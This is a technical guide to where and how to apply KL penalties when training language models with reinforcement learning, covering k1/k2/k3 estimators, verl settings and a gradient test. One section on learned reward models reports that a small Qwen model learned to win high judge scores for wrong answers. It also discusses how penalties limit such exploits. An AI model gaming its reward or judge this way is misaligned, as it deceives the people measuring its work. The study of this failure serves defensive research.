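k1 in the reward was ahead on every task and both models, which makes the result more convincing than any one of the averages. The final scores average 32 answers per question over three seeds. The paper's wording leaves open whether these were three separate training runs or three evaluations of the same model, and only separate runs would measure how much training itself varies.

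*What Broke & Why* cites a large relative margin on out-of-domain tasks as a reason to put k1 in the reward. The margin was large on Qwen, but on Llama it was under 4 percent, and most of Llama's gain was in mathematics.

The ranking also held in asynchronous training, where generation and training run at the same time. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic. They used Dr. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, answers of up to 4,096 tokens, β = 0.005 and an asynchrony level of 10, for up to 350 steps. Training was unstable with no penalty, with k1 in the loss, or with k3 in the reward. Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilised it, and k1 in the reward again scored higher in the final evaluation of Qwen2.5-7B.

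None of the four penalties has an unbiased sequence-level gradient in the asynchronous setting, so the result there is practical evidence for k1 in the reward but doesn't show that an unbiased gradient caused the improvement. It is also the clearest case in these experiments of a KL penalty helping, because a small β kept training from breaking down. In the on-policy runs, a larger β consistently lowered the scores.

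A further experiment tested the correction that puts the same estimator in both places. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on-policy for 150 steps at β = 0.1 in four ways:

| Penalty | Expected gradient of reverse KL | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct | best in-domain |
| k1 in the reward and the loss | correct | better than k3 in the loss |
| k3 in the reward and the loss | correct | best out-of-domain |
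| k3 in the loss | biased | worst of the four |

Three implementations of the correct gradient all beat k3 in the loss, so it is less likely that k1 in the reward did better because of one lucky run. Using k3 in the reward alone caused collapse, but it worked well once the loss supplied the missing part of the gradient.

The experiment still doesn't show which part of the correct gradient helped, because k3 in the loss differs from the other three penalties in two ways. Its direction follows forward KL instead of reverse KL, and it omits the divergence at later tokens. Using k2 token by token in the loss would have differed from k3 only in direction, but *A Comedy of Estimators* doesn't test k2.

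### k2 and k3 in the loss

Liu and colleagues kept the penalty in the loss and compared k2 with k3. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, k2 gave less variable rewards and response lengths, kept the policy's probabilities closer to the reference's, and left slightly more entropy. It also kept the 7-billion-parameter model closer to its reference. In the early and middle parts of that run, k3 sometimes reached higher reward and accuracy, but with larger fluctuations and shorter, more variable responses.

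Liu and colleagues conclude that k2 is the more stable choice, but their benchmark results complicate that conclusion. The next table shows average scores as percentages. The mathematics columns cover six competition and textbook benchmarks, and the general columns cover three multiple-choice tests (ARC-Challenge, GPQA and MMLU-Pro).

| Penalty | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general |
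|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| No penalty | 31.3 | 28.7 | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| k1 in the loss | 30.9 | 25.3 | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| k2 in the loss | 24.0 | 6.8 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| k3 in the loss | 24.1 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 25.5 |

At β = 0.5, k2 and k3 each removed about half of the benefit of training. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 22.4 points in mathematics without a penalty, 12.4 with k3 and 10.6 with k2. A β this high makes the effect of the penalties easy to see, but it would be a poor choice for training a good mathematics model.

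k2's steadiness is also partly a result of moving less. A policy that hardly changes will have steady rewards and response lengths, whichever estimator holds it in place. Scores were slightly higher with k3 in all four columns, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Without repeated seeds, differences of this size could be chance, and they're in any case what one would expect from a penalty that restrained the policy a little less. So the correct reverse-KL gradient brought no improvement in accuracy here, in contrast to the runs in *A Comedy of Estimators*.

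The general scores may partly reflect how clearly the models stated their answers. ARC-Challenge questions usually have four options, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.2 percent and the smaller one 3.5 percent, probably because they often failed to give an answer the grader could read. Mathematics training without a penalty raised the larger model's score to 81.7 percent, and much of that gain probably came from learning to state an answer clearly.

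The same effect might help explain the out-of-domain gap in *A Comedy of Estimators*. Qwen2.5-7B is a base model without instruction tuning, and the paper reports separate baselines for it with and without a chat template, the standard format for conversations. If a penalty lets such a model adopt a clear answer format sooner, its physics and biology scores would rise without any improvement in its knowledge of either subject. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was already instruction-tuned, and its out-of-domain gain was much smaller. This is a guess, and counting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones would test it.

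### Equal β is not equal strength

Most of these comparisons give each penalty the same β, but that doesn't make the penalties equally strong, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. As *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes, multiplying the reward by a constant c at a fixed β is equivalent to dividing β by c. GRPO's division by the standard deviation rescales the reward in this way relative to a penalty in the loss, so moving the penalty between the reward and the loss changes its strength relative to the reward even if β stays at 0.1.

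The choice of estimator also changes how strong the penalty is at a given β. For the earlier prompt, with one right and one wrong answer equally likely under the reference, k3 in the loss at β = 0.05 leaves the wrong answer with a probability of 2.4 percent. Reverse KL gives the same result at β = 0.27. By this measure, when both use β = 0.05, the reverse-KL penalty is more than five times weaker than k3 in the loss. Scores in the on-policy runs of *A Comedy of Estimators* rose as β fell, so k1 in the reward could come out ahead just because its penalty is weaker.

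However, that example can't supply a conversion factor for real runs. At β = 0.5, it predicts that k3 in the loss will hold the policy closer to the reference than k2 will, with 19 percent of answers wrong under k3 and 12 percent under k2. Liu and colleagues found the opposite. Their runs were short, while the example describes a policy that has converged and can adjust each answer's probability freely. The only reliable way to compare the penalties' strength is to measure how far each trained policy has moved from the reference.

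The difference in credit for later tokens and the way the code averages over tokens make the comparison even harder. *What Broke & Why* warns that the same recipe gives different results in TRL, verl and Open-R1 because they average over tokens differently by default.

*A Comedy of Estimators* reports two measurements relevant to the strength of each penalty, made on checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B with the MATH test set and MMLU biology. Forward KL from the reference stayed lower with k3 in the loss, and entropy stayed lower with k1 in the reward. Both results would fit with k3 in the loss being the stronger restraint at the same β. But k3 in the loss minimises a token-level forward KL, so it should keep forward KL low even if the two penalties were equally strong overall. The researchers say these measurements don't directly explain the difference in accuracy.

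Testing several values of β doesn't remove the objection, because with either penalty the on-policy runs scored best at 0.05, the lowest value tried. The best β for each penalty could therefore be lower, and the gap could be smaller there. The gap must shrink to zero as β approaches zero, because both penalties vanish.

### Reward at the same KL

A fairer test trains each version at several values of β, measures the KL of every resulting policy in the same way, and compares scores at equal KL. Among these three studies, only Tang and Munos came close to this. They plotted training reward against the reverse KL of whole responses. A larger β let the policy reach the same reward at a lower KL, as a working penalty should, except with k1 in the loss. The correct gradient and k3 in the loss gave similar curves. They plotted this comparison at β = 0.001 and say the curves are generally similar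 across values of β.

Tang and Munos attribute the match to the policy staying near the reference. They expect a difference in long runs where the policy moves further away. Their distillation experiment, in which the student started far from the teacher, supports this.

Another reason to expect similar curves, even far from the reference, is that different policies can have nearly the same average reward. In the example with three equally likely responses that earn 1, 0.5 and 0, training with k3 in the loss and β = 0.1 gives a final policy with an average reward of 0.937 and a reverse KL of 0.73 nats. Its forward KL is 1.01 nats, so the two divergences are no longer close. The reverse-KL optimum has the highest average reward possible at the same reverse KL, but that reward is 0.942, only 0.005 higher. The policies differ more in the probability of the worst response, which is 3.2 percent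 with k3 in the loss and 1.0 percent at the reverse-KL optimum, but a plot of average reward against KL could easily hide this difference.

Tang and Munos also measured only training reward, on one model, so their result doesn't contradict the advantage that k1 in the reward had on other tasks. But it makes that advantage harder to attribute to the gradient, because the one comparison at equal KL found hardly any difference, and the study that found a clear difference didn't equalise KL. Differences in KL could also explain the results of Liu and colleagues, where k2 had lower KL and slightly lower benchmark scores than k3, as if the two were at different points on the same curve of score against KL.

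Other work does not show that reverse KL is generally better for reasoning either. Forward KL did about as well as reverse KL or better in some runs of Regularized Policy Gradient and *EMA Policy Gradient*, although those methods changed other things too.

None of the three studies isolates the effect of putting the KL penalty in the reward rather than in the loss. The cleanest test would compare k1 in the reward with k2 on whole responses in the loss. The on-policy gradients of these two penalties match, so any difference in the results would come from how the algorithm handles the advantage. Liu and colleagues proved that the gradients match but trained no model with k1 in the reward.

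### Learned reward models

The KL penalty is used mainly because a reward model becomes unreliable on text far from what it was trained on. This problem largely doesn't arise when the reward comes from an automatic check, as it did in the three studies above. They therefore tested the penalty where it was least needed, and they don't establish whether the same ranking would hold with a learned reward.

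Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared a KL penalty with a different safeguard in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but didn't study whether the penalty should go in the reward or the loss. They trained with learned reward models, rule-based rewards and language models as judges. They note that some recent developers, including the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, and that doing so is riskier with a reward model or a judge.

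One alternative to a KL penalty is to penalise the squared size of the reward's gradient. If a small change in the weights changes the reward sharply, the policy is probably on a narrow peak of the reward function. If the true reward is smoother than that, the peak must be partly an error of the reward model. The method estimates how the gradient's size changes by comparing the gradient at the current weights with the gradient after a small step along it. This roughly doubles the number of gradient calculations but needs no reference model.

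Ackermann and colleagues prove the link between narrow peaks and reward errors only for continuous actions with a Gaussian policy, so the evidence for language models is experimental. They note that their theory doesn't rule out broad regions where the reward is wrong. In their experiments, gradient regularisation won more comparisons judged by a GPT model than a KL penalty did. It also stopped models from focusing on format in rule-based mathematics tasks and from exploiting a judge.

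In an example of judge exploitation, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on school mathematics learned to get high scores for wrong answers, even though its 1.5-billion-parameter judge had access to the correct ones. The gradient grew at about the time the true reward collapsed. Comparing KL placements by the judge's score alone would have missed this failure, so an equal-KL test with a learned reward also needs a separate measure of quality.

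They also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference with the current policy. On a summarisation task, resets led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate. This is somewhat surprising, because a reset lets the policy move further from the starting model. It suggests that distance from the starting model is an imperfect guide to where a reward model can be trusted, whether the KL penalty is in the reward or in the loss.

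The choice between k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss could still matter more with a learned reward than it did in the mathematics runs. In the earlier one-in-a-million problem, k3 in the loss let the rare response's probability rise to 90 percent, compared with 2.2 percent under the intended objective. That was an advantage when the response was right, but it would be a serious fault if a reward model scored the response highly by mistake. The policy would have to sample the response first, which is unlikely when the response starts out so rare, but becomes easier if milder, more common versions of the same exploit also earn extra reward.

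## Configuring a run and checking the penalty works

### Whether to keep a penalty

The first decision is whether to use a KL penalty at all. Without one, the trainer needs no reference model, which saves a forward pass over every response and the memory for a second copy of the weights. The policy can also move as far from the starting model as increasing the reward requires. Long reasoning can look quite unlike anything the starting model writes, so a penalty would discourage the change that training is meant to produce. DAPO dropped the penalty in 2025, and many later recipes have done the same.

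In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert reports that the GLM-5 team removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot AI's Kimi models, up to K3, use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. In TMax, a recipe he worked on for agents that operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to 0. He argues that long agent runs usually fail because the policy drifts from the program that samples its responses, before drift from the starting model becomes a problem. TMax's instabilities grew beyond ten assistant turns and were absent below five. Newer recipes therefore discard the gradient of tokens whose probabilities differ too much between sampler and trainer, which limits each step but doesn't keep the policy close to the starting model.

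The case for keeping a penalty is stronger when the reward is a learned model or a judge, or when it can verify only part of the behaviour. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trained agents to operate graphical interfaces and compared β = 0 with β = 0.005 on 7-billion-parameter models. Entropy fell sharply without the penalty, which the paper interprets as premature collapse, though the fall is partly expected because the penalty contains an entropy bonus. Step-by-step scores on recorded data also predicted success on live tasks better for models trained with the penalty, so a team that chooses checkpoints by such an offline test has a practical reason to keep it.

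For a short, synchronous run with an exact checker, β = 0 is a reasonable start, but the KL is still worth logging. Lambert shows a GRPO run on the open model OLMo-2-7B with no penalty. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL rose and then fluctuated, which he calls a healthy shape. He says a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. He also cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the forward KL from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting of older abilities with an R² of 0.96. One way to track this forward KL is to store a few hundred of the reference model's responses before training and score them with each checkpoint.

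### Moving the reference

One compromise is to keep the penalty but periodically reset the reference to the current policy, as ProRL did in 2025. Each reset returns the measured KL to zero, so the penalty limits how fast the policy drifts more than how far it drifts in total.

A reset also makes any exploit the policy has learned part of the new reference. It is safer to reset only to a checkpoint that has passed a held-out test, and to keep logging the KL from the original model. With KL in the reward, the reset makes the critic's targets jump, and an adaptive controller starts to lower β because the measured KL is near zero.

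Using a moving average of the policy's weights as the reference avoids the jump. With a decay of 0.99 per update, the reference trails a steadily moving policy by about 100 updates. *EMA Policy Gradient* notes that deep Q-learning almost universally uses such an averaged copy to get stable training targets.

### Choosing placement and estimator

The right choice depends mostly on how the algorithm computes advantages and how old its samples are.

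| Situation | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | k1 on each token, in the reward | The return credits earlier tokens with later divergence |
| Group baseline without division by the standard deviation (RLOO, Dr. GRPO) | k1 summed over the response, in the reward | It gives the gradient of J, up to a constant scale |
| Division by the group's standard deviation (GRPO), one update per batch | k2 in the loss | The division can't magnify the penalty in tied groups |
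| GRPO with several updates per batch | k3 times the importance weight, in the loss, with the gradient flowing through both | The weight corrects for old samples and restores reverse KL |
| GRPO with asynchronous sampling | The same, with the sampler's own probabilities in the weight | This also covers numerical differences between sampler and trainer |

A PPO run that makes a few updates per batch can keep k1 in the reward, since freezing the penalty causes only a small error. k1 in the reward also worked in the asynchronous runs of *A Comedy of Estimators*. If long responses shouldn't be penalized for their length, a token-by-token loss is safer than a summed penalty in the reward.

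The number of updates per batch is easy to miscount because it depends on the mini-batch size as well as `ppo_epochs`. The sample configuration for verl sets `ppo_epochs` to 1 but makes four updates per batch, because it splits 1,024 prompts into mini-batches of 256. Lambert describes one to four updates per batch as common practice.

### Library settings

verl's *Config Explanation*, last updated on 1 October 2026, documents a separate switch for each placement. The loss settings below belong to the group `actor_rollout_ref.actor`, and the reward settings to `algorithm`.

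| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `use_kl_in_reward` | False | Penalty in the reward |
| `kl_penalty` | `kl` (k1) | Estimator in the reward |
| `kl_ctrl.type` | `fixed` | Fixed or adaptive β, for the reward only |
| `kl_ctrl.kl_coef` | 0.005 in the sample file, 0.001 in the text | β in the reward |
| `use_kl_loss` | False | Penalty in the loss |
| `kl_loss_type` | `low_var_kl` (k3) | Estimator in the loss |
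| `kl_loss_coef` | 0.001 | β in the loss |

Both switches are off by default, so raising either coefficient alone does nothing. Since the documentation gives two defaults for `kl_coef`, set it explicitly.

verl's documented settings don't prevent both switches from being on, and the documentation says that the reference model loads when either or both are true. The description of `use_kl_loss` on the same page says that verl doesn't apply KL in the reward when the loss version is in use, but this isn't a reliable guarantee. It is safer to set the unwanted switch to False explicitly and print the final configuration at the start of the run.

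What happens with both on depends on the estimators. In the two-response example with the policy at 0.9/0.1, the default k1 in the reward at 0.005 and k3 in the loss at 0.001 give a gradient of 0.0014, about 40 percent more than the reward penalty alone. With k3 in both places at those coefficients, the gradient is

0.005 × (−0.202) + 0.001 × 0.400 = −0.0006,

which pushes the policy away from the reference. Only equal effective coefficients turn the double k3 into the correct gradient.

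The `k3+` option described earlier is a good choice for GRPO on fresh samples. verl also accepts the plus sign on other loss estimators, as in `k1+`, and with any of these options it differentiates k2. In an earlier release of verl, the function that computes the penalty receives only the log-probabilities of the policy and the reference, so it can't apply an importance weight. The gradient is therefore biased from the second update on each batch onward, unless another part of the code applies the weight.

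A similar trick from outside reinforcement learning is dangerous here. *The Chimera Estimator* (Yoshihara, 2026) reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k1, and shows that this stays stable in thousands of dimensions where k3's gradient explodes. It tested this on normal distributions, whose samples can be written as a smooth function of the parameters, so the gradient passes through the sample. The gradient can't pass through sampled tokens, so a language model trained this way would log a plausible KL while the penalty's expected gradient was zero.

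That earlier verl release also caps k3 at 10 for each token. k3 reaches 10 once the policy makes a token about 13.6 times less likely than the reference does, and automatic differentiation gives the capped value a gradient of zero. The cap prevents the worst gradient spikes, but it also stops the penalty from pulling back some of the tokens that have moved furthest, and it lowers the logged KL. It is worth checking whether the installed version still has the cap.

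With GRPO, the same code computes advantages from the summed token rewards and divides by the group's standard deviation plus 0.000001. When the reward includes a KL penalty and a group's task rewards are tied, that constant is far too small to keep the division from magnifying small KL differences. Setting `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` to False removes the division. For asynchronous runs, verl offers importance weights based on the sampler's probabilities, but they require `calculate_log_probs`, which is off by default.

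Other libraries have made different choices. Lambert reports that Open Instruct now applies a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss and that TRL deleted its adaptive controller in a rewrite. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library uses k3 for the KL term of its GRPO loss, according to its *k3_kl_token_estimate* page. *A Comedy of Estimators* warns that incorrect gradient estimators have spread to widely used public libraries, and cites TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. Before using OpenRLHF, SkyRL or any other trainer, you need to know whether a stop-gradient surrounds the KL, whether the KL enters the reward before or after normalisation, and whether the code sums or averages it over tokens. You can find out by tracing the KL forward from the line that computes it.

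### Setting β

When the penalty is in the reward, you can choose a starting β by deciding how much reward to subtract for a given drift. If a correct answer earns 1 and the policy will plausibly drift by 10 nats per response, β = 0.01 subtracts 0.1. You can then try values a factor of three apart in short runs and compare held-out scores as well as KL.

A fixed β is the usual choice now. The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used instead picks a target KL and adjusts β after every update. Lambert gives the rule as

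e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e).

Suppose the target is 6 nats. A measured KL of 6.6 gives e = 0.1 and raises β by 1 percent, while a KL of 9 reaches the limit on e and raises β by 2 percent. Doubling β therefore takes at least 35 updates. The original PPO paper describes a much more abrupt rule that doubles or halves β when the KL leaves a band around the target.

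The slowness matters at the start of a run, when the KL is near zero. If the policy takes 50 updates to approach the target KL, β can fall to 36 percent of its initial value by then.

An adaptive controller also works only if a larger β lowers the KL. With k1 in the loss, a larger β only adds noise, which can raise the KL, so the controller raises β again. Putting k3 in the reward can cause the same loop. It is worth running the gradient test below before turning on a controller.

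Units cause mistakes too. verl replaces the 0.1 in the formula with a step count divided by a horizon, which defaults to 10,000. If the calling code passes 1,024 as the step count, this gives 0.102, close to the original, but if it passes 1, β hardly changes in a whole run. verl's default KL target of 0.1 is tight if KL is summed over a whole response, but allows 50 nats over 500 tokens if KL is averaged per token.

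A controller is mainly useful for bringing different runs to the same KL so they can be compared fairly, but it doesn't determine which KL target is best.

*EXPO* (Lin, Gong et al., 2026) adjusts β by accuracy instead. It lowers β when the policy fails most of a batch, on the grounds that the reference is then a poor guide, and raises it when the policy succeeds. Upper and lower limits keep β near its initial value. Trained with this method, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 76.67 percent of AIME 2025 problems within 32 attempts, compared with 63.33 percent with ordinary GRPO. That is a difference of four of the 30 problems, and the average gain over six benchmarks was 2.66 points. The method also changed which questions the model trained on, so these scores don't show how much adjusting β contributed.

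### Retuning after a change of placement

Moving the penalty changes its strength, so the old β is only a first guess. For GRPO with a 0/1 reward, multiplying it by the typical standard deviation of the rewards gives a better one when the penalty moves from the loss into an undivided reward. After that, match the measured KL:

1. Take a checkpoint of the old run at a fixed step, say 200. Sample fresh responses to a fixed set of prompts at temperature 1 with no top-p limit, and average the summed log-ratio.
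2. Train the new version to the same step at three values of β, and measure each policy in the same way.
3. Interpolate on logarithmic scales to find the β that gives the old KL, and confirm it with a second seed.

Suppose the old policy had a KL of 6 nats, and the new version gives 14, 8 and 4 nats at β = 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. Log-log interpolation between the last two points gives β ≈ 0.016 for a KL of 6 nats. If the log-ratio of a response has a standard deviation of 10 nats, estimating the KL with a standard error of 0.5 nats takes 400 responses.

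If the old β was itself badly tuned, matching reproduces the mistake.

### A gradient test

A few lines of code can check which gradient an implementation produces. The test replaces the language model with a softmax over three answers, for which automatic differentiation can compute the exact gradient of reverse KL. The policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A batch with six copies of the first answer, three of the second and one of the third matches these probabilities exactly, so the batch average is the expected gradient, with no sampling noise.

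```
import torch

ref   = torch.tensor([0.2, 0.3, 0.5]).log()
theta = torch.tensor([0.6, 0.3, 0.1]).log().requires_grad_()
y     = torch.tensor([0]*6 + [1]*3 + [2])

lp    = theta.log_softmax(-1)
exact = torch.autograd.grad((lp.exp() * (lp - ref)).sum(), theta)[0]

logp, logp_ref = theta.log_softmax(-1)[y], ref[y]
k1   = logp - logp_ref
loss = (k1.detach() * logp).mean()     # k1 in the reward, with R = 0, beta = 1
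got  = torch.autograd.grad(loss, theta)[0]
print(exact, got)
```

Replace the line that defines `loss` with a call to the library's own code. Set the reward to zero and β to 1, and switch off baselines and normalisation. (A leave-one-out baseline would inflate the result by 10/9, because this batch isn't random.) The output identifies the penalty:

| Code under test | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
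|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | 0.360 | −0.149 | −0.211 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.400 | 0 | −0.400 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.040 | −0.149 | 0.189 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss, policy and reference swapped | 0.528 | −0.336 | −0.192 |

Testing with three answers is better than testing with two because it shows the gradient's direction as well as its size. For example, k3 in the loss leaves the second answer unchanged, whereas the correct penalty raises it. The mistake in the last row is easy to make because the swapped version is also never negative and still pulls the policy in roughly the right direction.

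A test for reused samples keeps the batch and its old log-probabilities but moves the policy to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The exact gradient is then 0.433, −0.208 and −0.224, which correctly weighted k3 reproduces. k3 with a stop-gradient on the weight gives 0.5, −0.1 and −0.4, and k2 without a weight gives 0.423, −0.215 and −0.208.

The normalisation needs a separate check, which you can do by running the advantage code at β = 0.001 and again at 0.01 on the earlier group of four correct answers, whose summed log-ratios are 2, 4, 6 and 8. With KL in the reward, the advantages should grow tenfold. If they stay the same, dividing by the standard deviation has cancelled β. verl does this division by default and gives advantages of about ±1.16 and ±0.39 at both values of β.

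Two checks need the real model. The first comes before any update, when the policy equals the reference and every log-ratio should be zero apart from rounding. If any isn't, possible causes are dropout, a difference in precision or temperature, and misaligned tokens. The second check is to train briefly from a checkpoint that has drifted from the reference, with all rewards set to zero so that only the penalty acts. The KL should fall. This check wouldn't work from the reference itself, because the penalty has no gradient there.

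### Symptoms, causes and checks

It helps to log the averages of both k1 and k3 during the run, because the two should agree over the policy's own samples. According to PyTorch, on tokens from any other source k3 is still non-negative but no longer estimates the KL in either direction, so k3 alone can hide the problem. A lasting gap between the averages usually means that the samples come from an older policy or a different program, or that the batch has missed rare tokens with a very large r.

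| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| KL rises despite a large β | Both switches are off; k1 is in the loss or k3 in the reward; clipping or a cap removes the penalty's gradient | Print the final configuration; run the gradient test; train a drifted checkpoint on the penalty alone |
| Negative KL estimates | Normal for k1 on single responses; a clearly negative average points to samples from another policy, top-p sampling or a sign error | Average several hundred fresh responses and compare with the standard error; a negative k3 beyond rounding error means the formula is wrong |
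| Sudden gradient spikes | k3 in the loss meets a token the policy has nearly abandoned; old samples lack a weight; importance weights are extreme | Log the largest π_ref/π and π/π_old in each batch, with the token; repeat the same batch with k2 or weighted k3 |
| Shrinking responses | A summed penalty charges for every extra token; tied groups favour the shortest answer | Plot the combined reward against length for correct answers only; compare a short run with the penalty in the loss |
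| Updates on groups with identical rewards | GRPO divides a reward that already contains the KL; with KL in the loss, a gentle pull towards the reference is normal | Print the advantages of a tied group at two values of β; remove the division, or filter groups by task reward alone |
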